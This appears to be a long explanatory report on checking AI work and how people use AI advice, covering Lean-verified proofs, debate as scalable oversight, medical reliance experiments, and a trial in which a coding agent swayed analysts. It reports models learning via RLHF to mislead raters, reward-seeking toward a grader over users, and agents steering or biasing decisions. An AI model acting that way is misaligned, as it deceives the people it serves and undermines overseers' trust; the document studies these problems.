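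Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. One estimate in the paper is stronger than the corresponding estimate in the Lean code. This mismatch doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, and they don't claim the written proof is wrong. But someone who uses the paper's stronger estimate in other work would be relying on a result that Lean hasn't checked.

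### Solved but not understood

Even with a correct proof, mathematicians may not understand much about why a theorem is true. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because people could rarely do it without new ideas, which others would then study, simplify and teach. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce solutions faster than mathematicians can study, simplify and teach them.

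In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them, and put the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis last. People also had trouble digesting OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI (quoted in Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

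Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes over time. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups was already too long for any one person to absorb fully, and he expects communities of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs as they did that one.

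How much people need to understand a proof depends on what they want it for. A programmer who only needs to know that an algorithm always gives the right answer can rely on a Lean proof, as long as it proves the right statement. But a mathematician who wants to extend the method needs to understand how the proof works.

### When a model learns to win approval

Most work has no checker like Lean's kernel. No program can prove that a legal strategy is sound or that a summary left out nothing important, so developers often train models on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This rewards answers that look right to the raters, even when they are wrong.

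In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, although nobody had told it to mislead anyone. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 points on the programs.

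The researchers also trained a model on actual correctness, which for programs meant passing every test. Its work became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, its explanations were often unconvincing, so evaluators tended to say they were unsure. A company that chose between the two models by user ratings could therefore pick the worse one. The models are old and the evaluators had little time, so the numbers don't apply to current systems, but developers still have to choose what to reward.

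Later researchers studied whether models learn to seek the grader's approval even when they believe their users want something else. This is hard to test because graders and users usually want the same thing. A model that starts writing code in a style it believes its grader prefers may just be assuming that the user would like it too. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained models on made-up documents to teach them that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another, then observed which the models did.

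They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run that had no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, or aiming for whatever the model believes its grader rewards. But the evidence comes from a single run of a model several generations old, and safety training might have changed the result.

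The harm from reward-seeking depends on the grader. To get Lean's kernel to accept a proof, a model has to produce a valid one or exploit a flaw in the theorem statement or the software, and people can look for such flaws. If the grader is a tired person with five minutes, a persuasive answer may be easier to produce than a correct one.

### Letting AIs argue in front of a weaker judge

A person who can't check a whole answer may still be able to judge a dispute about part of it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate based on this idea. It works as follows:

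1. Two strong AIs argue for different answers to the same question.
2. They take turns making arguments and attacking each other's claims.
3. A weaker judge, either a person or another AI, picks the winner.
4. If the debate is part of training, the winner gets the reward, which gives each side a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose one AI makes a mistake in a calculation of 1,000 steps. Its opponent can ask for the result after step 500. The mistake is in the second half if they agree on that result, and in the first half if they don't. About ten such questions narrow the disagreement to a single step, and the judge needs to check only that step.

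Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and nobody argues back. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the limits of these methods, describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed with the consultant more, and were less accurate, when the consultant was a stronger model.

Debate can help people judge more accurately. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments in which 507 participants answered questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. The researchers recorded participants' beliefs before the debate to separate its effect from what they already knew. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. On related topics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that increase could easily be due to chance. After the debates,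 people were still wrong more than 40% of the time, which would be far too often for a doctor choosing a treatment. When weaker AI models judged the debates, the results ranged from significant gains to losses.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives a likely reason for such mixed results. In its experiments, one model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. Debate beat consultancy in three of five combinations of models. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two combinations, the judge checked much less when there was a critic. Extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique provided most of the benefit with less computation.

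The researchers suggest checking both conditions before using debate. That is sensible, but it requires questions with known answers, and a judge that checks claims on short coding problems might be unable to do so on a 250,000-page proof.

Having models cooperate sometimes works better than having them debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step until they reached a consensus. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered two stronger judges' accuracy by 3.7% and 2.8%. The results by judge strength come from one pair of older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so they are a weak basis for choosing a method today.

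Debate also fails if both sides make the same mistake, since neither will point it out. An honest debater may know that a long argument is wrong but be unable to show the judge where. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020 after running debates between people. If the dispute is about values, there may be no right answer.

### Substitutes for checking

When nobody can check an AI's answer directly, its record on similar questions is one of the best substitutes. Questions whose answers become known later, such as whether a company will default within a year, provide a record that doesn't depend on how persuasive the AI was. If 90 of the AI's last 100 answers to such questions were right, its true success rate on questions like these is probably between about 84% and 96%.

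But building a record takes as long as the questions take to resolve. By the time anyone can mark ten-year forecasts, the model that made them will be ten years old. A ministry could use one-year forecasts instead, but it would have to assume that an AI that predicts next year's unemployment well can also predict the effects of a pension reform decades later. The record could also mislead if the model detects which questions someone will mark and answers those more accurately.

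A low number of known errors may also just mean that few people have looked. Buzzard reports that three of OpenAI's October papers, none with Lean code, had been retracted by mid-November because of a sign error. That is under 1% of the roughly 400 papers released without Lean code. But the papers had been out for only about five weeks, and many were very hard to read. Asking experts to check 50 of them, chosen at random, would give a more reliable estimate.

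Agreement between systems is another substitute for checking an answer directly, and it works well for the Riemann proof. Different people wrote the checkers in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. But their agreement doesn't show that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, because all the checkers were given the same statement. Language models are usually much less independent of each other and often make the same mistakes.

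Agreement among several models that an answer has no errors is therefore fairly weak evidence, but a specific error that one of them finds can be very useful. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had contacted Vakil about problems that different AI models had helped them find. A mathematician can check each reported problem in the draft without trusting the model that found it.

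## How people use AI advice

On average, experiments find that people with AI advice do better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Many people assume that a doctor advised by an AI is safer than either alone because each can catch the other's mistakes, but that works only if the doctor can tell which is mistaken when they disagree. A mathematician can check a specific error that an AI reports, but a doctor who gets a diagnosis from an AI often just has to decide whether to believe it.

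### The standard experiment

Researchers usually study advice with an experiment called a judge-advisor system, which psychologists first used for advice between people:

1. A person answers a question alone.
2. The person sees an adviser's answer.
3. The person gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first.

The first answer shows what the person would have done without the advice. When answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

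(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who guesses that a crowd has 100 people, hears 140 from an adviser and settles on 110 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives 0, and adopting it gives 1.

Researchers use two rates to measure how well people use AI advice on questions with right and wrong answers. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's right answer after starting with a wrong one. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep a right answer when the AI's is wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. A person who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance.

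Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested AI advice on 46 physicians in dermatology, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The AI, built on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout, searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cited its sources. With its help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

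| Physician's first answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

When the physicians were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%), a rate called relative AI reliance. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%), which is called relative self-reliance. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved after seeing the AI's advice and one got worse. But the AI alone was right in 644 of 736 cases (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored about five percentage points higher by accepting all its answers. Either the physician or the AI was right at the start in 94.0% of cases, so the two together could have done better than the AI alone.

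### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

The usual definitions of overreliance and underreliance make these results hard to interpret. The physicians did worse than the AI, which suggests that they followed it too little. But they also gave up 17 right answers after wrong advice, which counts as overreliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

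They look only at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and define reliance as the share of those in which the person goes with the AI. They then imagine an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the available information to choose between the two answers. The gap between this ideal and the real person has two parts:

- Reliance loss is what the ideal decision-maker would lose if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did.
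- Discrimination loss is the rest of the gap, which comes from following the AI on the wrong cases.

In Chanda and colleagues' data, either the physician or the AI, but not both, was right at first in 219 cases. The physicians went with the AI in 127 of these, assuming that those who gave up a right answer after wrong advice took the AI's answer. A perfect chooser would have followed the AI 171 times and got all 219 right. If limited to following the AI 127 times, a perfect chooser would have got 175 right, made up of those 127 and the 48 in which the physician was right. The physicians got 141 right. So of the 78 answers they lost, 44 (219 − 175) were reliance loss and 34 (175 − 141) were discrimination loss. No real person could choose perfectly, so these figures overstate how much the physicians could have gained. But they suggest that telling the physicians to trust the AI more would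 have solved only part of the problem.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that used questions from the American law school admission test. They found that people followed the AI slightly too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would have done little good.

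In another reanalysed experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also using the people's answers. The experiment was therefore unlikely to show that a person and an AI can do better together than the AI alone, however well people used the advice.

### Why AI predictions did not help radiologists

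Advice can also make experts worse on some cases. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The study used the average view of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

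In one study, radiologists saw predictions from a 2019 AI image classifier that was more accurate than 78% of them. Their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but were no more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did help. The AI's predictions helped when they were confident that a disease was absent, but made the radiologists less accurate when they were uncertain.

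To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own view:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

Odds are the probability that the disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is the number by which its prediction should multiply those odds. A radiologist who correctly combines the AI's evidence with their own counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new, and has b (the weight on the AI's evidence) and d (the weight on their own) both equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.87 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The statistical model also fitted best under the assumption that they treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came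 largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose 20% of patients like this one have a disease, and that after seeing a shadow on the X-ray, the radiologist puts the chance at 50%. The AI's estimate is also 50%. This raises the odds from 0.25 to 1, so the AI's evidence has a strength of 4. The radiologist should move to odds of 4, or 80%, if the AI's estimate is based on something the radiologist couldn't see, but stay at 50% if it is based only on the same shadow. A radiologist with the estimated weights would say 59% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

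Radiologists who only underweighted the AI would still have gained something from it. An uncertain prediction can become harmful when radiologists count the same evidence twice.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read each case, given how radiologists actually used the AI. Most cases were best read by the AI alone or the radiologist alone, and few by a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. If a missed disease cost less than $100, the AI would decide almost every case. At very high costs, radiologists would take part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output. They caution that this may not hold for generative AI, which can discuss a case as well as give a probability. A newer system that could read the clinical history would also reduce the radiologists' advantage.

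### Averages across hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured each difference with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. A g of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

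| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

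In decision tasks, people choose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks divide more naturally between person and AI, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts.

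Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. In one set of experiments with the same design, people classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. For fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. If so, AI advice works best for people who are already good at the task and need it least, and combining people with AI gets harder to justify as AI overtakes people at more tasks.

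Almost all of these experiments used older kinds of AI, so the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). AI agents found and read the studies, and the researchers checked samples of the work. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. It also sets a slightly too strict standard, because the researchers could pick the better of the two after seeing the scores, while a hospital, for example, has to choose in advance.

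Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the radiology findings. But the experiments differed in other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement.

### Trials with doctors

Trials with doctors take a long time to run and publish, so several of the newest ones test models that have since been surpassed by newer ones. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those who could use a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those with ordinary resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

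One possible explanation was that physicians didn't know how to question the model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) therefore set up a version of GPT-4 to compare its assessment with the clinician's, list their disagreements and comment on both. The 70 clinicians scored 82% with it when they went first and 85% when the AI did, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 87%, but its lead over the clinicians who used it could be due to chance. Presenting the advice better may therefore recover much of the benefit that physicians in the earlier trial missed, but it didn't produce a team that beat the AI.

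Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports an August 2026 trial in which 82 physicians at seven hospitals diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases, first alone and then with either a certified AI tool or ordinary search. Their accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% with search. The physicians with AI took 94 seconds per case, while those with search took 206. Yesil Science presents the extra speed as a danger, but the two groups were about equally accurate and equally confident, so saving almost two minutes per case looks like a benefit.

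People with less experience often gain more from AI advice. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model got 77.5% of their diagnoses correct, compared with 32.4% in the control group. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists.

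In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians revised their treatment plans after seeing an AI's recommendations. On specialist cases, which were outside their own field, their revised plans followed 60.4% of guideline recommendations, up from 30.2%. Following more of the guidelines doesn't necessarily help patients, though, and the paper cites earlier work in which language models recommended more tests and referrals than doctors did, at a higher cost.

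Inexperienced people are also the least able to notice bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The researchers gave ten correct suggestions to build trust, then made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a real product makes errors.

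### When human review adds errors

Some laws require a person to review an AI's decisions, but review can raise the error rate. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, or 5%. A reviewer corrects 40% of the errors, which leaves 30. The reviewer also wrongly overrides 3% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 28.5 errors and brings the total to 58.5, or 5.85%.

If e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils, the error rate after review is

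e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

This is lower than e only if ec is greater than (1 − e)w, or

c/w > (1 − e)/e

If an AI has a 5% error rate, a reviewer improves accuracy only by being more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong. The reviewer in the example is only 13 times as likely. To break even while still correcting 40% of errors, the reviewer could make no more than 2.1% of right answers wrong.

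Reviewers must meet a stricter requirement as the AI improves. When the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects must be more than 9 times the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. When the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, it must be more than 99 times. A reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and wrongly changes 3% of correct answers helps only while the AI is wrong in more than about 7% of cases. If a hospital kept that reviewer and upgraded its AI, review could therefore start to do more harm than good. The reviewer may also catch fewer errors as their skills fade from lack of practice.

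The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study fell well short of the break-even point. The AI was wrong 12.5% of the time, so they needed a ratio above 7. They ended up with the right answer in 34% of the cases the AI got wrong and a wrong answer in 10% of those it got right, a ratio of about 3.

Review can still be worthwhile if it catches the worst errors. In the example with 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 20 errors and adds 28.5, so review reduces total harm if the corrected errors are on average more than about 1.4 times as harmful as the added ones. The benefit must also outweigh the cost of the reviewer's time.

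A reviewer can also check only the cases where the AI is least confident. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 cases contain 35 of the 50 errors. If the reviewer sees only those 200 and performs as before, they correct 14 errors and add about 5, so the total falls from 50 to 41. This takes a fifth of the work, but it depends on the AI tending to be less confident when it is wrong.

### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

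Psychologists have found that people sometimes avoid algorithms and sometimes prefer them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform a person. Ibrahim and colleagues list past machine errors and overconfidence in one's own ability among the causes of such underreliance. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported "algorithm appreciation", in which people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than another person.

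These findings are compatible because the experiments tested different choices. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm's advice with another person's, and their participants hadn't seen the algorithm fail. Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose between a model's forecasts and human ones, often their own, after seeing the model make mistakes. Similarly, someone could prefer a navigation app to a stranger's directions, then stop using the app after it gives one wrong direction.

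People can also value an algorithm's advice and still use it too little. Suppose someone gives a person's advice a weight of 0.3 and an algorithm's advice 0.4, when the algorithm's record justifies 0.8. They favour the algorithm over the person but lose half the benefit of following it. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study seem to have done something similar. Only 16% of them thought the AI was inaccurate, yet as a group they gave its evidence far too little weight.

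Giving people some control can reduce their aversion to algorithms. In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Tightly limiting the adjustments also limits the damage a bad one can do.

### Which remedies work

Attempts to improve how people use AI advice have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experimental studies and counted seven in which the intervention improved people's reliance on AI, five in which it made reliance worse, and six with no clear effect. Twenty of the studies used novices, so the results may not apply well to professionals.

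The most popular remedy is to have the AI explain its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference. The 2026 update found that people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its answer, but this too may reflect other differences between the experiments.

A randomised experiment with 101 American radiologists shows why it is hard to isolate the effect of an explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. But asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%. On cases where its answers were equally good in every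 format, the reasoning had no significant effect. Advice mattered less in most of those cases, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from the reasoning itself.

The format of AI advice can also increase overreliance. Other radiologists in the experiment saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, which is how doctors often think through a case. When the top diagnosis was wrong, they chose it 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether its explanation was also wrong. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning instead followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time.

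Citations had a similar drawback in Chanda and colleagues' experiment. When physicians thought a source supported the AI's right answer, they switched to it 76.9% of the time, compared with 34.0% when they saw no support. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer from the AI, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 without apparent support. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so harder questions could explain part of the gap. Still, a hospital that adds citations to its AI should check whether the sources support the answers.

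Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average in the 2024 meta-analysis. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw exact probabilities and still misused the uncertain ones. A hospital could hide uncertain predictions from radiologists, but when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, the AI did better alone than with a radiologist. Accuracy figures may be more useful than highlighted evidence. People in Guo and colleagues' hotel review experiment were better at telling good advice from bad when they knew the AI's overall accuracy than when they saw which words had influenced it.

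Asking people to form their own view before seeing the AI's has shown little effect on accuracy. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who answered first scored three points lower overall than those who saw the AI's view first, a difference that could be due to chance. They did clearly worse on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. The AI also seemed to copy from the clinicians' answers, although it had been instructed to analyse the case independently first. A clinic that wants two separate opinions should therefore have the doctor and the AI each answer without seeing the other's response. Recording the doctor's first answer also lets the clinic work out how often its doctors reject good advice and accept bad advice.

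Training without feedback has also worked poorly. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists first saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output, read about its accuracy and passed a comprehension test. They still gave the AI's evidence too little weight and double-counted evidence they shared with it. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

Telling people whether the advice was right has worked better, at least for helping them judge an assistant's overall record. In Jones and colleagues' chatbot experiment, most people who got this feedback learned to resist an assistant that had always been wrong, but feedback also made people more likely to follow a reliable assistant when it made a mistake. To learn when to follow an AI, people probably need to see its record for each type of case.

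## Decisions with no agreed right answer

An AI can build a track record on a type of case only if someone can mark its answers right or wrong. Nobody can do that when a city council asks an AI whether the city should spend its money on bus lanes or a park. Ten years later, everyone may know how many people ride the buses and still disagree about whether the lanes were worth more to the city than a park. The council's question may have no single right answer, whereas a proof is valid or invalid even if nobody can read it.

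Trust calibration is hard to define for questions with no agreed right answer, because measuring how well a judge performs requires agreement on what counts as a good answer. The usual measures of reliance have the same problem, since they depend on knowing which advice was wrong.

### The case against calibration

Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the AI about distance. The mistake was not asking whether the shortest path was the best one, or whether to wait for the fog to clear.

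Decision theorists call a problem a small world if people can list the options and the possible outcomes. People may know the probabilities, as in roulette, or be able to learn them. In a large world, people don't know all the options, outcomes or goals, and may have no way to find out. The expected-loss formula for choosing between a doctor and an AI is a small-world tool, because using it requires knowing the possible errors and how bad each one would be. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply such methods to large worlds.

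Benk and Sokol argue that researchers have extended calibration from small worlds to large ones without checking that its assumptions still hold. Calibration requires a right answer and a standard that doesn't change in response to the AI's advice. Someone who asks an AI about changing careers may care more about free time afterward, and then judge the advice by preferences it helped create. Calibration also assumes that the options and goals are settled, although working them out is often the hardest part of the decision.

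Benk and Sokol argue that a better formal theory of calibration, such as Guo and colleagues' framework for measuring reliance, would not be enough, because it works only once someone has defined the decision problem. This fits Guo and colleagues' examples, which included exam questions and fake hotel reviews. Benk and Sokol would instead judge whether a decision reflects the person's goals and whether the person chose a suitable way of making it. But they don't test this approach, and they accept that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

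A more practical reply is that large-world decisions contain small-world parts. The council can check an AI's forecasts of bus passengers against later counts, even if it can't check the AI's view of what matters most. It could then decide how much to trust the forecasts and make the rest of the decision itself. This works only if people can tell which parts they can check and the AI influences only those parts.

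### The coin-flip trial

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of how far an AI influences the parts of a decision that people can't check. Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference, which uses data to estimate what causes what, spent about an hour working with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8. They had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end an advisory service for its members. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% but hadn't said how to measure productivity.

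Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions that each analyst faced:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Direct comparison, adjusted for other differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members' farms |
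| Weighting | Every farm equally | By production |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

A competent analyst could defend either option. A board that wants more food might prefer yield per hectare, while one worried about members' costs might prefer the other measure.

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent was instructed to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other option. The analysts didn't know about these instructions.

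On the first four decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. The technology site IT Home reported that experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, although a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

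The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was much weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option if the agent favoured it, though this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.069). There was also less data, because each analyst made only one recommendation. But the agent could still shape the recommendation through the earlier choices. According to 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), each of those choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, which is a lot when the board's threshold is 3% to 4%. In an exploratory analysis, the first four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

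When the researchers later asked analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. With a sample of 50, the margin of error is about 64% to 86% for the first figure and 8% to 27% for the second. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Someone who doesn't mention the AI agent isn't necessarily being dishonest, since people explaining a choice usually give their reasons, not where they heard them. People also overlook influences that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listed prices of houses. The prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as students, but the estate agents largely denied it. The coin-flip trial didn't include a human adviser, so it can't show whether a persuasive colleague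 would have had the same effect.

The analysts may also have been reasonably persuaded, since they were new to farming, the agent gave honest arguments, and neither option was wrong. But KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and that in 39% of decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. If the coin had landed the other way, most would presumably have accepted the opposite argument. This should concern a board that hired an analyst for independent judgment, though it may not matter to one that only wants a defensible analysis.

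Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Late registration gives researchers more room to choose an analysis that suits their results. It is very unlikely to explain a 72-point effect, but it is a reason for more caution about the weaker findings. The trial also used a single task with made-up data, and an agent told to take sides.

Without those instructions, the agent still chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. If three analysts each had an even chance of choosing either option, all three would agree 25% of the time. If each independently followed the same agent's preference 86% of the time, all three would agree 64% of the time, and a board could easily mistake that agreement for a consensus among independent experts.

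The agent may also have made the analyses better. IT Home reports serious flaws in method or code in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it. Analysts with AI took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for those without. But only 11 people worked without AI, and they had chosen to, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the randomised results. If the difference is real, the agent helped analysts avoid errors while also making many of the choices that can't be settled by checking for errors.

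Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the analyst's view first. Both would be easy to try, but the trial didn't test them.

### Beliefs that agents bring with them

In the trial, a coin flip set the agent's preferences, but an agent may also favour conclusions it already believes. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) gave four agents identical made-up data under different labels. In one task, the agents used 20,000 health records to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Yang called the exposure alcohol in some runs, COVID-19 vaccination in others and "exposure X" in the rest. In a separate test, all four agents had rated alcohol the most likely of the three to cause throat cancer and vaccination the least likely.

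In these data, the exposure caused cancer. Analysts could find the effect by adjusting for how patients differed before the exposure. If they also adjusted for later doctor's visits and medication, the effect shrank or disappeared. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 found harm in 100% of runs when the exposure was labeled alcohol, but in only 12% when it was labeled vaccination. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed the same pattern, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached much the same conclusion regardless of the label.

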